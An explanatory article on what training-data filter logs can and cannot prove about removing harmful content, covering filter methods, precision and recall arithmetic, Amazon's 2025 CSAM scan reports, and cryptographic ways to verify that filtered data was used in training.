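# Training-data filtering logs as evidence that harmful content was removed

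## How training data is filtered and what the log records

Training-data filtering removes unwanted text, images or other files from a dataset before a developer trains an AI model on it. Large language models learn from trillions of words, mostly from web pages copied by automated crawlers. That is too much for people to read, so developers write programs that discard duplicates, spam and pages in the wrong language. Many also try to discard harmful material, because they expect a model to struggle to produce what it never learned. Such material includes pornography, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and text that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

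These programs can produce a filter log, a record of which filter rules ran on which data and the resulting scores, decisions and counts. A developer may well cite this log to assure a regulator or a customer that the harmful content is gone. How much the log proves depends on what each step of the filter can detect.

Most filtering has little to do with harm. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes filtering that began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult sites was one of many rules, which also covered length, symbols, repetition and language.

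### One page on its way through the filter

Take an invented case: a blog post in English about growing a virus in a laboratory, with one photograph.

Whether a document enters the training data depends first on which sources the developer chooses. The Olmo team took web pages from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected 238 million academic PDFs in its own crawl, and got code from elsewhere. The team cleaned each source separately, so a rule that removes a virus protocol from the web pages won't remove the same protocol from the PDFs unless it is run on them too. Choosing sources takes little effort, but it sorts documents only by where they come from.

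A program then extracts the page's plain text, which already removes a lot. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a collection of German academic web pages, reports that failed extraction and a minimum length of about 300 characters together removed 58% of 1.88 billion page captures.

The filter checks the virus photograph by hash matching. A hash is a digital fingerprint computed from a file, and hash matching compares it with the fingerprints of files that experts have already identified as illegal or harmful. The photograph passes because its fingerprint is not on any list. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for developers whose products handle images, recommends a kind of fingerprint that still matches after someone has resized or compressed a picture. Developers need matching software and a list of fingerprints from a child-protection body such as the Internet Watch Foundation.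 The method suits known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which Amazon scanned its training data for in 2025. It cannot recognise new images, and for those OpenAI points to separate detection models.

The next filter is a blocklist, a list of words, phrases or web addresses that causes a matching document to be removed or sent for further checks. Several pipelines use the UT1 list of web addresses from the University of Toulouse. Schools usually use it to control what pupils can open, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). Such lists reflect their original purpose. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) breaks down a list of about 4.6 million banned addresses, originally meant for universities, and nearly 99% of the entries are adult sites. A laboratory blog would be on it only by accident. When the RefinedWeb team ran the list over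 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million, and a manual check of the most frequent matches found harmless news sites and blogging platforms.

Word-list filters check the text itself for listed words. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, built a small German language model and discarded pages on which more than one word in 200 was profane. That rule would miss the virus post, which needs a list of biological terms. Looking up words is fast and runs on ordinary processors, but it matches strings of letters regardless of their meaning in context. A list of biological terms can therefore flag a newspaper report on an outbreak because it shares most of its vocabulary with a laboratory protocol, and may miss a protocol written in slang.

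A classifier is a trained model that takes context into account and scores each item for how likely it is to belong to a harmful category. The developer sets a threshold and removes items that score above it. Classifiers learn from labelled examples. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained one on 10,000 texts that GPT-4 had rated for safety from 0 to 5. They ran it alongside a larger language model and used whichever score indicated more harm, because they preferred flagging safe text to missing harmful text.

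A classifier is only as good as the examples it learns from. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests the removal of single words and word fragments ("tokens") instead of whole documents. The paper acknowledges that its classifier flags text whose subject is related to a dangerous ability, while the ideal filter would remove the text that actually confers the ability. Such a classifier might give the virus post a high score even if the post is a history of vaccine research.

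Classifiers also take more computation. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) timed two of them on 100 billion tokens. A simple one that counts words and short phrases took 30 minutes, and BERT, a small neural language model, took 1,290 minutes. Developers therefore tend to run the fast checks first and save the slow ones for suspicious documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with a word list and a classifier for biological threats, using at most 0.83% of the computation needed for training.

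If the post scores below the threshold, it joins the retained set, the documents used for training. Otherwise it joins the removed set. Real pipelines have more than these two outcomes. For example, Gowtham and colleagues cut individual bad lines out of otherwise good documents and moved pages in other languages to a separate collection instead of deleting them.

### What a useful log holds

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose that developers keep a time-stamped record of a model's whole history, in a form that exposes later tampering. For training data they want it to cover sources, collection methods, filtering policies and the resulting versions of the dataset, along with who approved what and which exceptions they granted. They contrast this with model cards, the summary documents that developers publish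 at release, which capture a single moment. A filter log is one part of such a record. An outsider who wants to check a filter would need at least the following from it:

- An identifier for each item, so that a reviewer can look for the same item in the training set. The RefinedGAW team uses a hash of the extracted text. Since one changed character produces a different hash, the log should also name the extraction software and its settings.
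- The source of the item and the date of collection.
- The rule or model that checked it, with the version. The maintainer of UT1 updates it two or three times a week, so "we applied UT1" could refer to any of more than a hundred lists from a single year.
- The score and the threshold. When O'Brien and colleagues raised theirs from 0.0105 to 0.5, removals in the last phase of training fell from 4.96% of documents to 2.02%.
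- The decision, including edits and transfers to another collection.
- The number of items that entered and left each stage, with the stages in order.
- Any data that the developer added after filtering.

The order of stages affects the counts in the log because each document is counted only at the first filter it fails. In one Common Crawl snapshot, Gold and colleagues began with 2.3 billion documents, and language and text-quality rules left 3.7 million. The address blocklist then removed 42,578 of these, and the profanity rule removed another 33,421. The language rule had already removed any pornographic pages in French. If the blocklist had run first, as it did in the Olmo pipeline, it would probably have removed far more documents without changing the final dataset.

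Counts also need a clear total. The FLUX removal table lists 16.75 million tokens for one address blocklist, or 0.26% of the total, but that is only 0.004% of the 424.9 billion starting tokens listed in the same table. Perhaps the address rules ran on a smaller sample. A count of what entered each stage would show whether they did.

Data added after filtering is easy to overlook, because a log that stops at the last filter doesn't cover it. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful pages as explanations of the harm, which produced more than 100 billion tokens of training data. Gold and colleagues used a model to turn mediocre web pages into textbook chapters and blog posts, which added 73 billion tokens to their data. They instructed the model to produce its version even when the original was nonsensical or offensive.

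### Four outcomes and two formulas

Every filter can be right or wrong in two ways. Let *N* be the number of items before filtering and *p* the prevalence, the share of them that are harmful. Recall, *r*, is the share of the harmful items that the filter removes. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of the harmless items that it removes by mistake. Each item then has one of four outcomes:

| | Filter removes it | Filter retains it |
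|---|---|---|
| Harmful item | *Npr* (correct) | *Np*(1 − *r*) (the residual) |
| Harmless item | *N*(1 − *p*)*f* (mistake) | *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) (correct) |

Adding up the left-hand column gives the size of the removed set:

removed = *N*[*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The harmful items that slip through, in the upper right, are the residual:

residual = *Np*(1 − *r*)

Precision is the share of removed items that are harmful, or *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. It is easy to confuse with recall. Suppose a collection has one million documents, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter removes 900 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision is only about 8% despite its high recall. The residual is the 100 harmful documents left in the collection.

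The harm in the model depends on how many harmful documents the filter misses, and that number grows with the size of the collection. If one in a thousand of 9.7 billion documents were harmful, a filter with 99% recall would still leave 97,000 harmful documents in the training data.

A log records *N* and the number of removed items. It cannot provide *p*, *r* or *f*, because these depend on which items are harmful, and someone has to judge that independently of the filter. These values also differ by type of harm. A hash list may find nearly every copy of the images on it but no virus protocols, so a single recall figure for "harmful content" can hide the fact that a filter misses one type entirely.

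### Five claims in one sentence

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, complained in the blog post accompanying *Deep Ignorance*, its paper on biological threats, that some model developers report filtering for safety but none describe their methods, how much they removed or what effect it had. A typical statement of this kind, "We filtered harmful content from our training data", could mean any of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

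The weakest claim is that a rule existed, and the word list, threshold or code is enough to show that. Gowtham and colleagues, for example, publish the thresholds for their 13 stages. But a rule can exist without being used. The same team tried a filter for offensive words in earlier versions of its pipeline and dropped it from the final version, which kept more text and produced a model with better test scores.

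A developer may be making the stronger claim that the rule ran on the data used for training. Supporting that claim requires linking the log entries to the files that the training program read. Even an unusually open project does not automatically have this link. The Olmo team, for example, describes the training data it released as "reconstructions" of what it sampled during the training runs.

If the claim is instead that the filter removed a given number of items, the counts are the evidence, provided they cover the whole collection. Gold and colleagues processed 107 Common Crawl snapshots but give stage-by-stage counts for only one, which they treat as representative. They explain that counting across all of them would have taken too much computing power.

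To check whether the filter catches known categories of harm, meaning those that were defined before filtering and have labelled examples, a developer needs a test set of items already marked harmful or harmless. The developer can use it to measure the filter's recall and false positives. The number of items removed cannot replace this test because it includes both correct removals and mistakes.

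The public presumably cares most about the claim that the data left after filtering contains no harmful content of any kind, including kinds that nobody had defined or labelled when the developer built and tested the filter. The fact that a document passed every check is poor evidence for this claim. *Arya Forge* (2026), a paper on checking financial training data, states of its own quality checks that "absence of a finding means no implemented check rejected the record".

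## What filter rules and removal counts show

Filter rules and removal counts are the easiest evidence for a developer to publish because the rules exist before the filter runs, the filter counts removals automatically, and neither requires anyone to read the documents.

### The rules developers publish

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and their datasets. They looked for any description of how the developers kept harmful text out of the training data, and sorted what they found into eight strategies:

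- Authoritative sources: the developer trains only on established collections. Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and a corpus of books, with no further checks.
- Document seeding: a signal from elsewhere picks the web pages. The OpenWebText collection consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times.
- Quality filtering: a classifier compares each page with respected text, such as Wikipedia, and discards pages that differ too much. OpenAI did this for GPT-3.
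- Toxicity classifiers: a model scores text for hate speech or abuse, as in the Dolma dataset from the Allen Institute for AI.
- Word rules: a list of banned words decides. The best-known case is C4, a web dataset that Google released with its T5 model.
- Address blocklists, like the one used for RefinedWeb.
- Human involvement: people help to choose or label the data. For the BLOOM model, volunteers drew up a list of websites worth crawling.
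- Safety policy: the developer reports that it filtered according to its own policy.

Only some descriptions of filtering give an outsider anything to check. Google's report on Gemini, for example, mentions filtering "to remove harmful content based on our policies". Readers learn that Google had a filter and a policy, but not what either covers. Selecting authoritative sources, seeding and quality filtering are easier to describe, but none of them screens for harmful content.

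Stranisci and Hardmeier also list ten models whose reports don't mention filtering out harmful content, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Amazon's Nova. The omission doesn't prove the developers had no filter. Amazon scanned billions of items for CSAM in 2025, the year after its Nova report came out.

Developers used to disclose more about their filtering. Google released C4 in both a filtered and an unfiltered version, so anyone could compare the two. Stranisci and Hardmeier find that most recent developers publish neither their filtering code nor its results, with a few exceptions such as Dolma.

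### What a reader can infer from a rule

A published word list is most useful for showing what a filter cannot catch. Someone worried about the virus protocol from the earlier example can search the list for the protocol's terms. If none appears, they can conclude, without access to the training data, that this list did not remove the protocol.

The same list is weaker evidence that the filter caught something. The filter should have flagged documents containing a listed term, provided the filter ran, the program extracted the text properly, and the author used the usual spelling.

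Reading a list also gives a fair idea of the mistakes it will make. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two lists over web pages and noted the most frequent matches. For the C4 list, these included "sex", "porn" and "nude". The list would probably miss racist text that contains no obscenities. For a list derived from Hatebase, a database of hate speech, the matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", the last of which would flag many wedding announcements.

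Classifiers are harder to judge, because nobody can tell from a model's weights what category of content it flags. A reader who has the classifier can run documents through it and check the scores, but the threshold alone reveals little. Stranisci and Hardmeier removed sentences that scored 0.8 or more on either of two toxicity classifiers, Google's Perspective and the open-source Profanity Check. At that threshold, Perspective flagged 459 sentences and Profanity Check flagged 2,155, almost five times as many.

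The category name is not much better evidence of what a filter removed. A third classifier, which the Dolma team had used, flagged 2,649 sentences in the same test, close to Profanity Check's total. Both classifiers are supposed to find offensive language, but Profanity Check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. These figures imply that the two together flagged about 3,850 different sentences and agreed on only a quarter of them. A developer could replace one with the other, still report using a "toxicity filter" and remove largely different text.

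If the classifier or word list is secret, outsiders can't tell which types of harm it covers, which languages it works in, or what harmless text it tends to remove. They also can't tell whether the developer has changed it since the last report.

Developers have reasons for secrecy. People can use a public blocklist to reword a text so that it passes the filter. Fingerprints of CSAM go to companies that need them for detection. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material, had shared 12.1 million of them with 78 companies by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. But a developer can keep the fingerprints secret and still publish which list it used, the list's date and size, and how close a match had to be for the filter to remove a file. The closeness of the match can matter more than the list, as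 Amazon's case will show.

### What the rules take out along with the harm

The word list used to filter C4 was aimed at obscene pages, but it also reduced text about groups vulnerable to discrimination. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, a 2021 audit by Dodge and colleagues found that the dataset's filtering was associated with a drop in terms for these groups.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether other filters do the same. They took five samples from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program picked out people's names and looked them up in a database of 10.8 million individuals, built mainly from Wikidata, to find their gender and origin. Each sample held about 128,000 mentions of people in the database, two thirds of them Western men. They then applied seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed. Their "post-colonial" groups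 include ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity Check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
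| Quality (resembles Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality (resembles OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harm consistently remove more mentions of women than of men. Their figures support this well for the C4 list, the Dolma classifier and Profanity Check. The support is weaker for Perspective, where the gap between Western women and men is about four mentions per sample. The Hatebase list removed post-colonial men slightly more often than Western women.

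A higher removal rate for women also doesn't prove that the filter made mistakes. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most frequent occupation was pornographic actor, and a filter against pornography is supposed to remove such pages. Still, the model learns from the remaining data, which contains fewer mentions of women. The test covers only people well known enough to be in the database, so it can't show what happens to text about everyone else.

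The two quality filters removed far more than the others and were poor at finding harm. The one based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. It therefore raised the share of flagged sentences in the data by about a quarter. A developer could truthfully report that this filter had removed 45% of sentences, even though the remaining text would be more toxic on average.

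OpenAI ran into a similar side effect with images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train its image generator. The team wrote a description of each category, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, trained classifiers on them and improved the classifiers with further rounds of human labelling. It then set the threshold to remove as much harmful material as possible, even if many harmless images were removed too, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break OpenAI's rules.

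The mistakes were unevenly spread. An earlier model trained on the filtered data produced almost only images of men for the prompt "a ceo". OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased. The team counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less.

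OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight. It trained another classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one. An image with a probability of 80% resembled those that the filter tended to remove, so it counted four times in training (0.8 divided by 0.2). With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values. A complete log would have to include the weights, because a list of removed and retained images doesn't fully describe what the model learned from.

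### Why equal counts can hide unequal results

Both the caption count and the table above compare removals across groups. Developers more often publish only a single total, which is a poor indicator of how much harmful content remains.

Suppose two developers each filter 100 million documents and remove one million. Developer A's collection contained 500,000 harmful documents, and the filter caught 490,000 of them. Developer B's contained 2 million, and the filter caught 800,000.

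| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents before filtering | 100 million | 100 million |
| Documents removed | 1 million | 1 million |
| Harmful documents before filtering | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Harmful documents removed | 490,000 | 800,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 510,000 | 200,000 |
| Precision | 49% | 80% |
| Recall | 98% | 40% |
| Harmful documents left | 10,000 | 1.2 million |

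Both developers' logs would show 100 million documents processed and one million removed, but Developer B's training data contains 120 times as many harmful documents as Developer A's.

A reviewer who relied only on checking the removed documents by hand would be misled even further. They would find that 80% of Developer B's removals were justified but only 49% of Developer A's, and might well conclude that B had the better filter. B's percentage is high because its filter removed only the obvious cases and its collection held so many harmful documents that some were easy to find.

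A short derivation shows what is missing. Let *C* be the number of harmful documents that the filter correctly removed. A reviewer can estimate *C* by multiplying the number of removals by the precision. If the filter's recall was *r*, the collection must have contained *C*/*r* harmful documents to begin with. Subtracting those that the filter caught gives the number left over:

residual = *C*/*r* − *C* = *C*(1 − *r*)/*r*

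For Developer A, the residual is 490,000 × 0.02/0.98, or 10,000. For Developer B, it is 800,000 × 0.6/0.4, or 1.2 million. Without *r*, the reviewer knows only that the collection originally held at least *C* harmful documents, and the residual could be anywhere from zero to many times *C*.

A larger removal count is ambiguous. If a developer removes twice as many documents as last year, the web may contain more harmful content, or the developer may have collected more data. The filter may also be catching a larger share of the harmful documents (higher recall) or removing more harmless ones. Only higher recall would make the remaining data cleaner.

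### Amazon's million reports

Many people misread the removal count from Amazon's 2025 scan of its training data. The company collected images and videos from the public web and compared them with a database of known CSAM before using them to train its models. Amazon scanned "billions" of items that year, according to its transparency report, and removed 1,098,047 possible matches. It reported each one to NCMEC's CyberTipline, because US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM.

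In July 2025, before the public had heard about the scan, the New York Times wrote that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images of abuse flooding the internet. Researcher Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the mistake to NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single "Generative AI" checkbox. Companies ticked it for AI-generated pictures, for users' attempts to make them, and for old photographs found in training data. All of Amazon's reports were of the last kind. The newspaper's correction still described the reports as AI-generated material and attempts to create it, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*.

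A Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), revealed the real origin in January 2026. This corrected one misreading, but headlines about a high volume of CSAM in Amazon's data encouraged another. The article itself quoted an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" with "a high percentage of false positives". Matching of this kind can allow for small differences between two pictures, but the more difference it allows, the more unrelated pictures it will match.

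NCMEC complained instead that its staff could do nothing with the reports, because Amazon had not told them where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. NCMEC later told Pfefferkorn that the reports didn't include the file or its fingerprint, so it could not check whether a match was genuine. It learned about the false positives only about a week before the Bloomberg article. According to The Star, Amazon said it had got the data from outside sources and didn't have the details.

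The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) cites NCMEC's finding that none of the 1.1 million reports was actionable. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. Amazon had in effect kept a count without much of the information needed to check it. A record of each item's source would also have helped the police.

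Amazon (2026) replied in an April letter to the committee's chairman that human reviewers had checked the detections and confirmed 4,376 of them as CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.60%, were false positives, and Amazon withdrew those reports. It also gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed items where it had them, so it must have been able to recover at least some information about sources.

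### What the review measured

Of Amazon's reports, 99.60% were wrong, so the scan's precision was 0.40%. The share of harmless files that it wrongly flagged was much smaller. "Billions" of files means at least two billion, so 1.09 million mistakes is at most about one in every 1,800 files. Nearly all the reports were wrong because real matches were so rare that even this low error rate produced far more false reports than true ones.

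The review also did not measure recall, because Amazon's reviewers looked only at files that the scan had flagged. Any CSAM the scan missed was among the billions of files it let through. With 4,376 correct removals, the formula for the residual gives about 44 missed files at 99% recall, 4,376 at 50%, and more than 39,000 at 10%. The information Amazon has published is consistent with all three recall rates.

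Amazon's loose matching makes very low recall less likely for the images in its database. The company accepted a million false alarms to avoid missing real cases, and matching this loose should catch most resized or slightly altered copies. This argument covers only known images, however, because hash matching can't recognise new ones.

OpenAI had faced the same limit when it built the DALL·E 2 filter. The team asked people to label images that the classifier had flagged. OpenAI notes that this reduced false alarms but did not help find the harmful images that the classifier missed. To find those, the team searched the whole unlabelled collection for images that looked similar to harmful examples the classifier tended to get wrong. Amazon's published account does not describe a comparable search.

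### How Amazon compares with other companies

Besides Amazon's reports, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 12,000 reports in 2025 of CSAM in AI training data. Amazon's original figure was about 90 times that number, but its confirmed total after the review was little more than a third of it.

Even this comparison is uncertain, because nobody has published a review of the 12,000 reports like the one Amazon carried out, and some of them may also be false positives. They are also reports rather than individual images, and NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes them as cases in which the companies themselves said the material came from training data. Another 133,000 AI-related reports contained too little information for NCMEC to tell how AI was involved, and some of those may belong in the same group. The January article also quoted an NCMEC official as saying Amazon's peers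 had made only "a handful of reports", which is hard to reconcile with 12,000.

Nobody knows how many files the other companies scanned, which fingerprints they used or how close a match had to be. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported possible CSAM in their training data. Anthropic said it scans its data and has not reported any, and Meta did not comment on whether it had found any. A company could report little because it chose its sources carefully, because it trains on fewer pictures, or because its scan requires a close match and misses altered copies. Ranking companies by number of reports would treat these cases as equally good.

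It would also reward companies for searching less thoroughly. Amazon's numbers brought it bad headlines and a Senate inquiry, and it has since changed its scan to produce fewer false positives. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) states that people now check each detection from the public web before Amazon files a report, and that the reports include the file and its web address. Human checking should improve precision without reducing recall, as long as the reviewers are accurate. Additional automatic filters, which Amazon also mentions, might discard some real matches as well as false ones. The number of reports for 2026 will presumably be much lower either way, and no one will be able to tell from it whether the training data is cleaner than in 2025.

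### What counts can reveal

Counts become more useful when a developer breaks them down. They still can't measure recall, but they can show where to look for problems.

A good first step is to compare removal rates by source. If a filter removes one page in a thousand from most websites but one in twenty from a particular forum, then either the forum has much more harmful material or the filter wrongly flags the way its users write. Reading a few dozen of the removed pages can show which. The RefinedWeb team did a similar check on the most frequent matches to its blocklist of web addresses and found ordinary news sites among them.

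Calculating a removal rate requires the number of items that went into the filter as well as the number it removed. Amazon's spokesperson said that about 99.97% of its reports came from "non-proprietary" data, which leaves about 300 from other sources. These figures don't show that the rate was higher for public sources than for private ones, because the two rates could be the same if nearly all the files Amazon scanned were public.

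The totals also change when a developer changes the filter. O'Brien and colleagues' removals, for example, fell by more than half when they raised their threshold. Comparing versions is therefore informative, and the best method is to run both on the same sample, so that any difference must come from the filter. The items that only one version removes are then worth reading. A drop in removals from one year to the next is much less informative if the data also changed.

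Readers also need to know why a filter changed. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that, for its next image generator, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. This left more training data and reduced the bias against images of women, which the broad filters had removed disproportionately. Someone who saw only a lower removal count might have concluded that OpenAI had become careless about harmful images, when it had tried to make the filtering more precise. The count also can't show whether the new filters missed more harmful images. The system card's phrase for the change, "lowered the threshold", can be misread, because lowering the threshold makes a filter stricter if it removes everything above a certain score. A log should therefore state whether the filter removes items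 above or below the threshold.

If the log keeps the scores of all documents, including those the filter retained, a reader can also see how many score close to the threshold. Suppose a filter removes every document that scores above 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would change almost nothing if nearly all documents score below 0.1 or above 0.95. But if 400,000 documents score between 0.75 and 0.8, the lower threshold would remove all of them, and the developer needs to justify choosing 0.8. These borderline documents are a sensible place to look for harmful material that the filter missed.

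A classifier can also be wrong about text that it scores far from the removal threshold. For example, a type of harm that was absent from its training examples may score close to zero. A log with few borderline cases therefore doesn't show that the classifier was accurate.

Finally, categories with no removals are worth checking. A count of zero for pornography is expected in a small collection of textbooks but would be very surprising in a billion pages from the open web. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, a non-profit organisation that makes tools for detecting CSAM, told Bloomberg that anyone who collects enough of the internet is going to get some. A zero in such a collection may mean that an earlier stage had already removed the material, that the word list was in English and the pages were in Thai, that the filter crashed, or that nobody ran it on that part of the data.

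## Showing that the logged filter ran on the data used for training

A filter log is the developer's own account of what it did. Someone at the company could have run the filter on only half the data, changed the threshold later or typed in the counts by hand, and the log might look the same. An outsider can rule out much of this if the developer freezes its data and its log before the audit begins, then lets the auditor check random parts of both.

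### Committing to a dataset

A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that, in practice, only one exact dataset could have produced. Developers usually compute it for a large collection with a hash tree. A program first computes a cryptographic hash of each document. Unlike the fingerprints used to match pictures, this hash changes completely if someone adds a comma. The program then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until only one value, the root, remains. The developer publishes the root and keeps the documents private.

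Suppose the collection has eight documents, and the virus post from the earlier example is the third. To prove that the post was in the collection, the developer gives the auditor the post and three hashes: the hash of document 4, the joint hash of documents 1 and 2, and the joint hash of documents 5 to 8. The auditor hashes the post, combines that hash with the other three and checks that the result equals the published root. Doubling the collection adds only one hash to the proof. For 9.7 billion documents, the size of the Olmo web data after deduplication, the proof needs 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

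To make a filter checkable, the developer needs one tree for the data before filtering and another for the data the filter kept. The developer also needs to publish a hash of the filter, including its word lists, classifier and threshold.

A commitment shows that the data has not changed since the developer published the root, but not that the developer committed to everything it had collected. A developer could commit to a clean collection and leave a second one undisclosed. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proposes proofs about models relative to a committed dataset, explicitly excludes the case where the developer forges the dataset before committing to it.

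### Making the log tamper-evident

The log needs similar protection. In a tamper-evident log, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes the virus post's score from 0.9 to 0.1, the hash of that entry no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry.

The developer could still hide the change by recomputing every later entry. It therefore has to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, perhaps once a day, so that a rewritten log would not match the hashes the outsider holds. This method only exposes changes made after an entry was written. To find out whether the entry was true when it was written, someone has to run the filter again.

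### Rerunning the filter on a sample

Rerunning the filter on everything would be expensive and would give the auditor access to all the data. A random sample is enough to catch large errors:

1. The developer commits to the original collection, the filter, the log and the retained set.
2. The auditor picks documents at random. This has to happen after the commitment, because a developer that knew the sample in advance could filter those documents properly and skip the rest.
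3. The developer supplies the documents with their hashes, and the auditor checks them against the root.
4. The auditor runs the committed filter on the documents and compares the scores and decisions with the log. Processors round numbers slightly differently, so tiny differences in a classifier's scores are normal.
5. The auditor checks that the retained documents are in the retained set and the removed ones are not. Proving absence is easy if the developer has sorted the tree by hash, because it can then show the two neighbouring hashes between which the missing one would have to lie.

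A clean sample is stronger evidence the larger it is. If a share *q* of the log entries is false, the chance that a random sample of *n* entries contains no false ones is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1% and a sample of 300, that chance is about 5%, so the check would probably catch a developer with that many false entries. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes a sample of about 3,000, and a log covering 9.7 billion documents could still contain nearly 9.7 million false entries.

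The rerun is therefore good at catching a developer that skipped an entire large source, but it would rarely detect a few hundred documents deliberately exempted from the filter. Sampling each source separately helps, since a small source might otherwise contribute no documents to the sample.

### Linking the dataset to the model

A successful rerun does not show whether the developer trained its model on the retained set. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call a protocol that settles this question a "proof of training data". In their protocol, the developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

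The first safeguard concerns randomness. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. Choi and colleagues require the developer to derive both from a seed computed from the dataset:

seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *s*)

Here *H* is a cryptographic hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the documents, ∘ joins one value to the next, and *s* is a random number the developer chooses. Changing a single character in one document produces a completely different order. This makes it very hard for a developer to train on one dataset and later find a more benign one that would account for the same model.

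The auditor then tests whether the model was trained on the documents when the developer claims it was. Models predict a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect later fades. Checking 1% of the documents is enough to see whether the improvement appears at the expected checkpoint. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the auditor reruns it and compares the resulting model with the developer's checkpoint.

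For filtering, the concern is that a developer might train on everything it declared plus some harmful documents it didn't declare. The memorisation test can't find these documents because the auditor doesn't know which ones to test. Retraining part of the run can reveal undeclared data. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added 5% extra data to one segment of a training run and detected the addition by retraining that segment. Going by their batch size, they added about 25 million tokens, whereas a few hundred virus protocols might total one or two million. They acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places.

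*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses this weakness by recording every training step as it happens. For each step, a program running alongside the training code adds a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after the step to a signed, append-only chain. The program also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. In the paper's tests, this caught added data that the 2023 method missed.

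An auditor who repeats only some of the steps can still miss the falsified ones. If the auditor repeats 1% of steps, the chance of repeating none of the falsified ones is about 5% when the developer falsified 300 steps, and 99% when it falsified only one. Repeating more steps lowers this chance but takes more compute.

The chain also lets a verifier ask whether training used a particular document. This would directly check the removed set, since training should have used none of its documents. However, a developer could falsely claim to have left a document out, and Liu and Sharma offer protection against this only if the verifier has both the model and the training data, which few commercial developers would hand over.

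### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly on committed data without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the developer commits to its dataset and model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can then request the result of any calculation on the dataset, along with a proof that it is correct. To check a filter, they might ask how many training documents score above the removal threshold, which should be zero.

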